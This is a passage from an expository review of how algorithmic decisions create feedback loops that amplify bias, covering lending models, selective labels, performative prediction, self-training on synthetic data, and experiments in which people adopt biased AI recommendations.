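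Kallus and Zhou also proved that the correction does work if past decisions depended on group membership alone. If a lender threw away half of group B's applications at random, for instance, the people on record would still resemble the people who apply. Prejudice that operates through income, address or credit history is harder to remove. Small changes in the past decision rule can also reverse which group the model disadvantages. Using old credit card records, Kallus and Zhou removed the tenth of cardholders with the lowest incomes, and a supposedly fair model then disadvantaged younger people over a wide range of cut-offs. When they instead removed the tenth with the lowest income per dependant, it disadvantaged older people.

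Their largest test used New York's records of police stops. They trained a model to predict whether a search would find a weapon, as if police would use it to choose whom to stop, and adjusted it so that it wrongly targeted 11 per cent of innocent people in every racial group in the records. They then reweighted the records to match the city's population by race and police precinct. The rate stayed at 11 per cent for white people but rose to 14 per cent for Black people, 15 per cent for Black Hispanic people and 20 per cent for white Hispanic people. These estimates depend on the assumption that people whom the police stopped showed the same outward signs of suspicion as others of their race in the same precinct, which seems unlikely, since officers are supposed to stop people because of such signs. The proofs are stronger evidence than the percentages, but they cover only a single round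 of decisions, so they establish that a bias can survive correction but not that it grows.

### Reweighting and what it requires

Reweighting can also correct the lending example. The lender approved 3 in every 8 of group B's low scorers, so each of the 15 on record should get a weight of 8/3. Together they then represent 40 people, and the calculation gives the model's true approval rate of 60 per cent. This requires the lender to have kept the applications of the people it refused.

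One of the method's two further assumptions is that everybody had some chance of approval. If the lender had never approved a low scorer from group B, its records would contain no such person to count more heavily. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) calls this assumption rarely reasonable for such data, because the data never include outcomes for people whom human experts find easy to reject.

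The other assumption is that past decisions depended only on information in the file, or at least on nothing else related to repayment. A loan officer who met the applicants, or a parole board that questioned the prisoner, may have noticed something missing from the data. The low scorers the officer approved would then be better risks than those she refused, and giving them more weight would make the refused group look safer than it was. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such information leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

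*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines what can be learned, when these assumptions fail, about the best combinations of fairness and accuracy an algorithm could achieve. If the original decision-maker had information the algorithm lacks, the data generally narrow the answer only to a range, and an exact answer requires both assumptions. A bank that reports a single figure for its model's fairness to all applicants therefore relies on both, even if it has not checked them.

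### When badly served users leave

People can also disappear from a system's data by giving up on it. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies this in services such as speech recognition. Developers usually train a speech recogniser to minimise its average error. If speakers with an uncommon accent supply 10 per cent of the recordings, they count for only 10 per cent of that average, so developers can often reduce it by making the recogniser work better for the other 90 per cent, even if it serves the minority worse. If some of the minority then leave, the group counts for even less when developers train the next version.

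Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups that began with 1,000 users each and a classifier that was equally accurate for both. In each round, users left in proportion to the classifier's errors, and 1,000 new users joined each group. When chance left one group slightly smaller, the retrained classifier became more accurate for the larger group, and after 500 rounds almost none of the data came from the smaller one.

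This doesn't always happen, and a simpler example shows what it depends on. Suppose a service must choose one number for all its users. Half want −1 and half want +1, and each user's error is the squared distance between the service's number and the one they want. The mean, 0, minimises average error and gives everyone an error of 1. After each round, a share e^(−error) of users stays, here 37 per cent, and newcomers replace the rest.

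Now let chance make the +1 group larger by a small fraction ε and the −1 group smaller by the same fraction. The mean moves to ε. The larger group's error falls to about 1 − 2ε, which raises the share of its users who stay by a fraction of about 2ε. Since the group was already larger by ε, the number who stay is larger by about 3ε. Those who stay make up 37 per cent of the next round's users and the number of newcomers hasn't changed, so the new imbalance is

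0.37 × 3ε ≈ 1.10ε

The imbalance grows by about 10 per cent per round, so even a tiny one eventually pulls the service towards satisfying one group alone. For groups that start out equal in size and error, the condition that Hashimoto and colleagues prove can be rearranged into a formula for this multiplier:

k = r + sc/n

Here r is the share of users who stay, s is the extra share who leave for each unit of additional error, n is the number of groups, and c measures how strongly a shift in the mix of users moves error from one group to another. The fair balance is unstable if k is greater than 1. In the example, r and s are both 0.37, c is 4 and n is 2, so k is 1.10. If c were 2, k would be 0.74 and chance imbalances would fade away. A model flexible enough to serve both groups well has a c close to 0, so the loop dies out even if many users leave over a small increase in error.

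Hashimoto and colleagues propose a remedy called distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst plausible mix of users instead of the actual one. The training procedure ignores errors below a threshold and penalises larger ones by the square of the excess, so the worst-served users count most. Developers must choose the smallest group size they want to protect, but they don't need to know who belongs to which group. In the simulation with two groups of 1,000, the method kept accuracy at about 80 per cent.

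The researchers also tested their method on an autocomplete program. Online workers copied tweets in African-American or Standard American English, then answered a survey about the program. The researchers used the answers to simulate how the user base would change. With their method, the estimated share of users in the African-American English group who would keep using the program rose from 70 to 85 per cent, while the share in the other group fell slightly. The researchers did not observe users leaving, and the workers may have been copying a dialect that was not their own.

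The model doesn't transfer easily to lending or parole. Prisoners can't switch to another parole board. Loan applicants can go elsewhere, but they respond to refusals rather than prediction errors. An applicant whom a bank wrongly approves has no immediate reason to leave, and one it correctly refuses may never come back. Hashimoto and colleagues call their method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, partly because the badly served people it protects may not be the group that has historically faced discrimination.

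### When a model labels its own training data

Filling in refused applicants with predictions is one case of a wider problem, in which a model's outputs become labels for its successor. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out when the resulting bias stays within limits. Suppose that each newly trained model adds at most δ to the bias in its training data, and that a share h of new records has fresh human labels, while the current model labels the others. If the added bias settles at B, the training data contain (1 − h)B of it, and the next model brings the total to (1 − h)B + δ. Setting this equal to B gives

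B = δ/h

Taori and Hashimoto prove that the added bias stays within this limit however many rounds follow, provided that δ doesn't rise as the dataset grows. The limit is 2δ if people label half of the new records and 5δ if they label a fifth, and there is no limit if they label none.

The size of δ depends on how the model turns uncertainty into labels. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of female health workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to distinguish them. A program that always picks the most likely label will label every woman a nurse, so the next dataset contains too many nurses. If it instead labels each woman at random, choosing "nurse" two thirds of the time, it makes more mistakes about individuals but keeps the overall proportion right. A bank that uses an all-or-nothing cut-off resembles the program that always picks the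 most likely label.

Experiments showed both stable and unstable behaviour. In an image dataset in which half the pictures were dogs, the share that the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds, even when the model supplied 80 per cent of new labels. Its accuracy improved because the dataset was growing. The shift was much larger for photographs of activities that skewed female, such as cooking. The original data labelled about 70 per cent of the people in them female, but the first model labelled 90 per cent female, so δ was about 20 points. After 16 rounds, the share labelled female reached 97 per cent when the model supplied 80 per cent of new labels and 95 per cent when it supplied half. Activities that skewed male became more male in the same way.

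For a lender, the hardest condition to meet is the supply of fresh human labels, which the proof assumes come from the same population as the original data and contain no added bias. A lender sees repayment only from the applicants it accepts, so collecting more repayment records doesn't provide the correction the formula requires. The proof also assumes that the mix of applicants never changes, which excludes the possibility that some people stop applying to the bank. And it measures bias relative to the original human labels, so any prejudice already in those labels counts as zero.

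Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, trained a series of image classifiers, each on labels from the one before, with no fresh labels. On two sets of coloured digits, accuracy fell by 10 to 15 per cent over 40 generations, and differences in treatment between two artificial groups widened. When the images also came from a series of generators, each trained on its predecessor's output, the smaller gender group in a set of celebrity faces vanished within ten generations. Using real data for half of the training set slowed the decline considerably.

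The most useful warning for banks and employers is that an audit can miss a model's decline in accuracy and fairness if its labels come from an earlier model. When Wyllie and colleagues compared each classifier with labels from its predecessor, it appeared almost perfectly accurate and showed almost no difference in error rates between groups. The damage was visible only when they used the original data for comparison. A bank that tested a new credit model against outcomes filled in by the old one could get the same false reassurance. However, the rates of decline in the study don't predict how quickly a credit model would deteriorate, because they come from image data and a deliberately severe design in which synthetic data came only from the immediately preceding model.

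### Language models

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that a similar loop already operates in language models. People who work with a biased model adopt its biases, their decisions produce biased outcomes, and those outcomes enter the text and feedback used to train the next model. The paper cites evidence that some biases are stronger in newer models. This is consistent with a loop, but developers also change model size, data and training methods between versions, and the paper doesn't separate these causes.

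Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested one part of the loop in a controlled setting. They trained a small model of about half a billion parameters on 27,752 professional biographies written by people. They then had it write new biographies and trained it on those, repeating this process for five rounds. After each round, they had it identify the professions of real people and scored how differently it treated men and women in the same job, with zero meaning no difference.

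| Training round | Gender gap, model continues real openings | Gender gap, model writes from three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 |

When the model continued the opening words of real biographies, the gap grew by nearly half. When it wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the gap rose for two rounds and then fell almost to its starting point. But the model was also losing its ability to do the task, so the fall hardly counts as a recovery. Its accuracy at identifying professions dropped from 80 to 72 per cent, and its score on a general knowledge test fell to about the level of random guessing.

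Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before a model's general abilities visibly decline. The first-round results support this, since the gap widened in both versions while the general knowledge score fell only slightly. But when the model continued real openings, the gap widened most in round 4, after that score had dropped from 42 to about 36 per cent.

In another version of the experiment, each round restarted from the same initial model, so only the synthetic text carried over. With continuations of real openings, the gap jumped to 17.5 in the first round, later dipped, and ended at 17.9. This looks more like a single increase that persisted than steady amplification. The experiment covers only gender and occupation in English biographies, and larger models may behave differently, especially if their developers filter synthetic text or keep adding human writing.

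## Models in which decisions change the people being judged

A bank's decision affects an applicant's prospects as well as the bank's records. Researchers who model the effect on applicants have found that a rule that treats two groups equally today can leave the weaker group worse off later. They have also found that a policy that looks expensive for the lender sometimes recovers its cost.

### How a loan can harm the borrower

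Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled a single round of lending. In their notation, π(x) is the share of a group with credit score x, τ(x) is the chance that the bank approves someone with that score, and Δ(x) is the average change in score that a loan brings. People whom the bank refuses keep the score they had. The group's mean score therefore changes by

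Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

A lending policy causes active harm if Δμ is below zero, stagnation if it is zero and improvement if it is above zero.

Suppose that repaying a loan adds 75 points to a score and defaulting removes 150. For a borrower who repays with probability p, the expected change is

Δ = 75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

The expected change in a borrower's score is zero when p, her chance of repaying, is two thirds. If her chance is 75 per cent, a loan raises her expected score by 18.75 points, and if it is 60 per cent, a loan lowers her expected score by 15. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank needs an 80 per cent chance of repayment to break even. It will then refuse people with chances between 67 and 80 per cent, even though a loan would, on average, have raised their scores.

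In an invented group A of 100 people, 10 have a 90 per cent chance of repaying, 20 have a 75 per cent chance, 30 have a 60 per cent chance and 40 have a 40 per cent chance. The table shows how the group's mean score changes as the bank approves more of them, starting with those most likely to repay.

| Share of group A approved | Repayment chance of the last person approved | Change in mean score |
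|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | +5.25 |
| 30% | 75% | +9.00 |
| 60% | 60% | +4.50 |
| 70% | 40% | −1.50 |
| 100% | 40% | −19.50 |

Liu and colleagues call the graph of these changes the outcome curve. It rises while the bank is adding people who gain from a loan and falls once the bank adds people who lose. Here the best approval rate for the group is 30 per cent, and active harm begins at 67.5 per cent.

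A bank that only maximises profit stops at 10 per cent. It causes no decline, because it requires an 80 per cent chance of repaying, which is above the borrowers' break-even point of 67 per cent. Liu and colleagues prove that such a bank never causes a decline when its bar is higher than the borrowers' break-even point. They think it normally is, since a bank loses the sum it lent when a borrower defaults but earns only interest when she repays. It would not be higher for a lender whose charges were so high that it profited from people with a 60 per cent chance of repaying.

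Profit maximisation can still widen the gap between groups. Suppose that 70 of every 100 people in group B have a 90 per cent chance of repaying, and the other 30 are split evenly between chances of 75, 60 and 40 per cent. The bank approves the 70, which raises B's mean score by 36.75 points, while A's rises by 5.25. The bank's decisions have therefore widened the gap by 31.5 points in one round, even though neither group's mean score has fallen.

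If a regulator requires demographic parity, meaning equal approval rates, the bank picks the common rate that sacrifices the least profit, so the result depends on the size of each group. If A supplies 100 of every 1,000 applicants, the bank chooses 70 per cent. Dropping to 60 per cent would avoid 10 bad loans in group A, each with an expected loss of twice the profit on a good loan, but it would give up 90 profitable loans in group B. At 70 per cent, A's mean score falls by 1.5 points, which counts as active harm. If the groups are equal in size, bad loans to A cost the bank more in total, so it chooses 30 per cent, which raises A's mean score by 9 points. That is better for A than profit maximisation, but B gets far fewer loans.

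Equal opportunity, which requires equal approval rates among people who would repay, doesn't always prevent the harm. When A supplies a tenth of applicants, the bank approves about 68 per cent of A under this rule, and the group's mean still falls by about 0.6 points. The rule can even reduce lending to the weaker group. If a fifth of A had a 95 per cent chance of repaying and the rest had a 5 per cent chance, a profit-maximising bank would already approve 83 per cent of A's creditworthy members, compared with 78 per cent of B's. The cheapest way to equalise those rates is to turn away some of A's low-risk applicants. Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each lead to improvement, stagnation or decline.

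"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" tests which outcome is likely in practice, using summary figures from 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. The simulated population is 18 per cent Black and 82 per cent white, and the paper again assumes that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. When the bank breaks even on borrowers with an 80 per cent chance of repaying, demographic parity lowers the mean score of Black borrowers. Equal opportunity and profit maximisation have similar effects on that group, and neither lowers its mean score. When a default costs the bank ten times what a repaid loan earns, the break-even point rises to 91 per cent and none of the three policies lowers the group's mean score. The score distributions are real, but the result depends on the assumed score changes. If a default removed only 75 points, anyone with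 a better than even chance of repaying would gain from a loan on average, and demographic parity would look much safer.

The case for intervention is also stronger when the bank underestimates a group's scores. Suppose the bank gives 20 people in group A a 75 per cent chance of repaying when their real chance is 85 per cent. Each of them would gain 41.25 points on average from a loan, but a profit-maximising bank refuses them all. Raising A's approval rate to 30 per cent would then lift the group's mean by 13.5 points, compared with 9 if the scores were accurate. Liu and colleagues prove that a bank that systematically underestimates a group's scores approves too few of its members, so a fairness rule can raise approvals by more before it harms the group. Selective labels make such errors hard to detect.

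As an alternative, Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank could aim for the largest rise in the disadvantaged group's mean score, within a fixed limit on lost profit. If the limit were large enough, the bank would approve 30 per cent of group A, whatever the size of group B. The method depends on a good estimate of how loans affect borrowers. The basic model treats refusal as harmless, so it would need to be changed for parole, where refusal keeps a prisoner out of work. Liu and colleagues show how to add an effect of refusal to the formula.

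### Self-fulfilling expectations

People also respond to decisions they expect. In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) showed how employers' low opinion of a group can become correct even if its members started with the same abilities as everyone else.

In one model, workers decide whether to train for a skilled job before they meet an employer. The employer can't see who has trained, so it relies on a test and on its beliefs about the worker's group. In an invented example, trained workers pass the test 30 per cent of the time, untrained workers fail it 60 per cent of the time, and all other results are unclear. The job is worth $10,000 to a worker, and workers' training costs are spread evenly between nothing and $10,000. Hiring an untrained worker costs the employer one and a half times what it gains from hiring a trained one.

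If employers believe that 60 per cent of group W has trained, they expect 42 trained and 16 untrained workers in every 100 to have unclear results, so they hire everyone with an unclear result. Training then raises a worker's chance of getting the job from 40 to 100 per cent, which is worth $6,000, so 60 per cent of W trains. If employers believe that only 30 per cent of group B has trained, they expect 21 trained and 28 untrained workers in every 100 to have unclear results, so they reject everyone with an unclear result. Training then raises the chance of getting the job only from zero to 30 per cent, which is worth $3,000, so 30 per cent of B trains. The employers' beliefs about both groups are correct, but their own hiring standards created the difference in training.

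No single employer can fix this, because workers train before they know which employer they will meet. Coate and Loury therefore ask what happens if the government requires equal hiring rates. Suppose group W makes up 90 per cent of workers in the example. Employers comply by raising B's hiring rate to match W's, since cutting W's rate would cost them more. This means hiring some people from B who fail the test, which gives untrained workers in B a good chance of a job and weakens their incentive to train. The share of B that trains rises but levels off at 40 per cent.

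| | Group W | Group B, no rule | Group B, equal hiring rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who train | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Trained workers hired | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Untrained workers hired | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| All workers hired | 76% | 9% | 76% |

Employers still correctly believe that B is less qualified. If the government dropped the rule, employers would again reject B applicants with unclear results, and training would fall back to 30 per cent. Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium. Under the rule, 60 per cent of both groups could also train, but in this example only if employers expected that from the start.

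Coate and Loury prove that requiring equal hiring rates eliminates the stereotype if a stricter standard always reduces the share of workers hired, even after counting the extra people who train to meet it. As a rough guide, the policy works when the test is a weak indicator of training, or when training is a poor investment for the average worker even with the strongest incentive. They expect rewards paid directly to workers to be more reliable. In the example, a $6,000 bonus for members of B who get the job would raise the share who train to 48 per cent, just above the 46 per cent at which employers start to accept unclear results. Members of B would then gain much more from training, and 60 per cent would still train after the bonus ended.

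Kidd, Carlin and Pot tested the model in a laboratory in *Experimenting with Affirmative Action* (2008). Participants' behaviour matched most features of the outcome in which the stereotype disappears, but departed from the predicted patronising equilibrium. This is some reason to think that equilibrium is harder to sustain among real people than in the model, although a laboratory game leaves out most of what influences people's choice of career.

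In *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, Hu and Chen (2017) reach a more hopeful conclusion about a rule that applies only to temporary, entry-level jobs. In their model, firms must hire for these jobs from each group in proportion to its share of the population. They can then fill permanent jobs as they like, using workers' records. Each generation of successful hires makes training cheaper for the next generation of their group. Hu and Chen prove that the two groups converge on the same outcomes, after which firms would hire in equal proportions even without the rule.

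Their model avoids the patronising equilibrium partly because employers can see how much a worker has invested in education. Workers must meet the standard for their group to get an entry-level job, and their later pay depends on performance. The proof also assumes that both groups have the same range of ability. The long-run outcome can be better for some workers and worse for none than under hiring that ignores group membership, but this stronger result requires unmet demand for skilled workers. Group-blind hiring leaves the gap in place because a single standard is harder to reach for people who face higher training costs, so only the most able members of the disadvantaged group are hired.

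### One standard for two different groups

*The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) drops Coate and Loury's assumption that a test works equally well for both groups. An article from Microsoft Research illustrates the model with a university that admits students by their SAT scores. Qualified students score above 1200 in one group and above 1500 in the other. A cut-off of 1400 gives students in the lower-scoring group less reason to study, so fewer of them are qualified the next year. The university responds by raising the cut-off to 1500, which discourages them further.

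A simpler numerical example shows how the university gets stuck. On a test marked out of 100, qualified members of group 1 score between 60 and 100, and unqualified members score below 60. In group 2, the dividing score is 80. Scores are spread evenly within each range, and the groups are the same size. The university gains as much from admitting a qualified person as it loses from admitting an unqualified one. If it could identify qualified people perfectly, 40 per cent of each group would find it worthwhile to become qualified.

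A cut-off of 80 is perfectly accurate for group 2 but excludes half of group 1's qualified members. This halves that group's incentive to become qualified, so only 20 per cent of its members do. Per 100 members of each group, lowering the cut-off to 60 would admit 10 more qualified people from group 1 and 15 unqualified people from group 2, so the university keeps it at 80. Had the university started at 60, 40 per cent of group 1 and 30 per cent of group 2 would have become qualified. Raising the cut-off to 80 would then have excluded 20 qualified people from group 1 and 17.5 unqualified people from group 2, so the university would have kept it at 60. An intermediate cut-off can also persist, but any small disturbance pushes the university towards 60 or 80.

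Separate cut-offs of 60 and 80 would solve this problem, and 40 per cent of each group would become qualified. Liu, Wilson and colleagues prove that separate rules always work if a perfect rule exists for each group. When no perfect rule exists, as is usual, separate rules can entrench the disadvantage. A group judged alone may have a good and a bad equilibrium, as in Coate and Loury's model. If few of its members are qualified at the start, it can be trapped in the bad one when a shared rule would have lifted it out.

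In a simulation based on the 2003 credit data, separate rules by race raised the share of white and Asian people able to repay and lowered it for Black and Hispanic people. These changes were below three percentage points under one assumption about the cost of becoming creditworthy, but other assumptions produced drastic differences. Separate cut-offs by race may also be illegal in lending.

Subsidising the cost of becoming qualified, for example by paying tuition, creates a better equilibrium whether or not a perfect rule exists, but the group may not reach it. In the simulation, a very large subsidy for Black people made their qualification rate rise and fall in a repeating cycle, and large subsidies for one group sometimes reduced investment by the other groups.

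### Stable predictions and good ones

A prediction is performative if people's use of it affects the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a general theory of models that make such predictions. For example, *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes a disease forecast that leads governments to take drastic action, after which the disease spreads less than predicted.

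Write D(θ) for the data that result when people live under model θ, and L(θ, D) for that model's error on data D. A stable model S and an optimal model O satisfy different conditions:

S minimises L(θ, D(S)) over all θ

O minimises L(θ, D(θ)) over all θ

A model is stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model. It is optimal if it has lower error than any other candidate model when each is tested on the data it would produce.

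Suppose a bank charges risky borrowers more interest and the higher payments cause some of them to default, so that a predicted default rate of θ leads to an actual rate of 0.1 + 0.5θ. If the bank first predicts 10 per cent, 15 per cent will default. If it then retrains the model and predicts 15 per cent, 17.5 per cent will default, and with further retraining the rate approaches 20 per cent. The model is stable there, because a prediction of 20 per cent produces a default rate of 20 per cent. Its average squared error is 0.16. If the model predicted no defaults, 10 per cent of borrowers would default and the error would be only 0.10. The stable model is therefore not optimal, and it leads to twice as many defaults as a prediction of zero.

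An optimal model can also be terrible for borrowers. If the actual default rate were 0.1 + 0.9θ, where θ is the predicted rate, a bank that predicted certain default would charge so much interest that everyone defaulted, and its predictions would always be correct.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that the data a stable model induces cannot show that the model is suboptimal. Coate and Loury's employers have the same problem, because their own records support their belief that group B is less trained. An auditor who only compared predictions with outcomes would find nothing wrong with those employers, or with the bank that predicts 20 per cent.

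Perdomo and colleagues also worked out when repeated retraining leads to a stable model. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes that this analysis does not model what people want and assumes that their data respond smoothly to the model. A lender can use such results to judge whether its model will become stable, but needs other evidence to judge whether borrowers will then be better or worse off.

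### When a fairer policy costs the lender less

Meeting a fairness criterion in every round of decisions may not produce fairness over the whole period, and may even harm the disadvantaged group. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) describes this as a central finding of research on long-term fairness, citing the simulations in *Fairness Is Not Static* (D'Amour et al., 2020). The 2026 paper itself examines when a fairer policy ends up costing the lender less.

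Their argument concerns applicants just below the lender's break-even point. Take a bank that needs an 80 per cent chance of repayment to break even and an applicant with a 79 per cent chance. Lending to her costs the bank, on average, only a twentieth of the profit on a good loan. Suppose she repays and her score rises, so that her chance of repaying another loan is 88 per cent. A second loan would then earn an expected two fifths of the profit on a good loan. If she defaults, the bank can refuse her next time. If it had refused her at the start, her score would not have improved and it would have refused her again.

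Valdrighi and colleagues prove that a lender in this position does better, once its decisions have changed the population, if it gives fairness more than a small weight. The result requires that approving a disadvantaged applicant at the break-even point makes her, on average, a better prospect for the lender than refusing her would. If the lender counts only profits and losses on its loans, this means that repaying one loan must make her more likely to repay the next.

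The result also depends on how the lender defines fairness. It holds if the lender improves access for the worst-off group without lowering any group's approval rate. If the lender equalises the groups partly by refusing more of the advantaged group, the result holds only if the lender gains more from one group than it loses on the other. The disadvantaged group must also not overtake the advantaged one, because that would open a gap in the other direction.

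The researchers tested this on 500,000 simulated applicants drawn from the 2003 credit data, with a default costing five times what a repaid loan earned. Repayment added 75 points to a score, default removed 150 and refusal removed 50. Lowering the cut-off for Black applicants from about 655 to about 580, while leaving it unchanged for white applicants, improved access without increasing the lender's later losses. When the lender instead tried to equalise approval rates, it also raised the cut-off for white applicants. The lender did best financially when it ignored fairness.

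These comparisons score each policy only on the population it creates and leave out the lender's losses on the initial loans. Those losses are tiny for an applicant with a 79 per cent chance of repaying but grow as the cut-off falls. A lender deciding whether to adopt the policy would want to count them too.

Valdrighi and colleagues warn that a lender's results can also improve because its borrowers become less likely to repay. This can happen when the lender judges its model by accuracy, which counts refusing someone who would have repaid as an error. In an extreme simulation, repaying a loan added nothing to a borrower's score and defaulting removed 150 points. Approving more Black applicants then reduced their average chance of repaying. The lender's accuracy later improved, however, because people who had defaulted now had such low scores that refusing them was usually correct. The apparent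 gain disappeared when the lender counted only profits and losses on its loans.

### Few tests against long-run records

Researchers have done little to fit these models to long-term data on people. The credit simulations by Liu, Dean and colleagues, by Liu, Wilson and colleagues and by Valdrighi and colleagues all start from the same 2003 data. Those data supply the distribution of scores and the repayment rate at each score, but the researchers had to assume how loans change scores or what it costs people to become creditworthy. Hu and Chen's convergence results are theorems about an idealised labour market.

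Liu, Wilson and colleagues write that collecting the data they need on how people respond over time would require randomised controlled trials, and they ask readers not to treat their simulations as policy recommendations. A lender could get some of this data more cheaply by tracking the later credit scores of applicants just above and just below its cut-off, who differ little except in whether they got a loan. Measured changes could then replace the assumed 75- and 150-point changes, at least for people near the cut-off.

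## Experiments with people who use biased algorithms

In most of the lending and hiring models above, a rule turns a score into a decision, but often a loan officer, recruiter or judge sees the score and then decides. Bias can therefore also spread through people. Someone who works with a biased model may learn its errors, and an organisation may then use that person's judgments as labels for another model. The loop is complete if the first model was also trained on people's judgments. Most experiments test only how a model's advice affects people.

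### From people to a model and back

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, came closest to reproducing the whole feedback loop. They showed 50 participants 100 groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but participants answered "sad" 53.1 per cent of the time. Most of this small bias came from the first quarter of the trials.

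The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgments and tested it on 300 new groups, half of which were again sadder. The network classified 65.3 per cent of them as "sad". When they trained it on correct labels instead, it was 96 per cent accurate and almost unbiased.

Two further tests help explain the jump from 53 to 65 per cent. When the researchers took correct labels and changed just enough of them to make 53 per cent "sad", the network reproduced that three-point bias. When they used random labels, 53 per cent "sad", the network labelled every face "sad". Random labels contain no information about the faces, so the best guess is always the more common label. The participants' labels, which were right 63 per cent of the time, fell between these extremes. A model is therefore likely to exaggerate bias most where human judgments are least consistent, which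 is a greater concern for ratings of job candidates than for records of loan repayment.

Another 50 people did the task alone for 150 trials and then with the network for 300. On each trial with the network, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. They switched in 33 per cent of the cases where the network's answer was different. Their first answers also shifted towards "sad", although they gave these before seeing the network's answer for that group of faces. They answered "sad" 49.9 per cent of the time when working alone. With the network, their first answer was "sad" 56.3 per cent of the time on average, rising from 50.7 per cent in the first block of trials to 61.4 per cent in the last.

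For comparison, Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with 50 people who had studied the original participants' answers. These people answered "sad" 54.8 per cent of the time, not significantly more than the original group. The researchers showed these answers to new participants and also misled two groups of 50 about whether the answers came from people or an AI.

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Switched when the answers disagreed | Rise in "sad" first answers |
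|---|---|---|---|
| Network | An AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| Network | A person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People | An AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | A person | 11% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

Participants deferred to other people's answers nearly three times as often when those answers were labelled as an AI's. They also learned more bias from the AI's actual answers than from people's answers, regardless of the label.

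The average bias roughly doubled between the first participants and the last, from 3.1 to 6.3 points above an even split. This was amplification over one pass through the feedback loop. Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the last group's answers, so the bias might not double again. People working alone also tended to lose their initial bias with practice, which would slow the amplification if they spent time away from the network.

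People absorbed much less of the bias in another task. Glickman and Sharot asked 120 participants to estimate what percentage of dots on a screen were moving right. Participants committed to an answer before seeing one from an algorithm that overstated the percentage by about 25 points, so they could learn from the algorithm but not copy it. Their estimates went from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high. In a longer version with 50 people, the bias reached about 5 points, a fifth of the algorithm's. An accurate algorithm reduced participants' average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, though the measured influence was about equal.

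A third experiment, with 100 participants, used Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When the researchers asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85 per cent of the results showed white men. Participants looked at photographs of six people who differed in race and gender and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32 per cent of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38 per cent afterwards, while the choices of a comparison group that saw abstract patterns hardly changed. The experiment measured the effect immediately after exposure, and Glickman and Sharot leave open how long it lasts. Their research involved 1,401 people, including those in supplementary experiments.

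### Racial bias in hiring recommendations

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested the effect of advice in a setting closer to a real decision. The University of Washington researchers recruited 528 people online to screen candidates for 16 jobs, half of them high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half low-status, such as housekeeper. For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five men to interview. Four of the men were equally qualified, of whom two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention. The candidates' names and memberships in student or cultural associations indicated their race.

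Each participant first chose without advice, then saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. The researchers simulated the recommendations but based the moderate bias on the racial preferences of three real language models. Some participants saw the reverse of those preferences. Everyone had to pick three people, so a valid choice always favoured one race by two to one.

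| Recommendations for high-status jobs | Recommendations favouring white candidates | Participants' choices favouring white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

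Participants followed the recommendations whichever group they favored, so prejudice against one group can't explain the result. They copied moderate bias almost exactly and severe bias a little less than fully. Their choices were much more biased than choices made without advice, but no more biased than the advice itself. If an employer trained its next model on these choices, the training data would be about as biased as the recommendations, and any amplification would have to come from the training. Wilson and colleagues did not train such a model.

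Some participants took an implicit association test before screening candidates. This timed sorting task is meant to reveal unconscious associations, here between race and status. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), bias dropped 13 per cent when participants began with the test. The paper gives weaker support for this. Taking the test first was associated with less stereotyped choices overall, but no comparison between individual conditions was significant. The result also doesn't show that the test made people more resistant to biased advice in particular.

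Recognising the bias seemed to help some people. Among participants who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias changed choices by only 4 per cent on average when it matched common stereotypes, but by 49 per cent when it ran against them. Experience of hiring made no detectable difference, though that analysis was exploratory. Lost trials also weaken the data. The researchers discarded the 15 per cent of trials in which participants picked the unqualified candidate, and lost several hundred more because of an error in some recommendations.

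### Uneven use of a risk score

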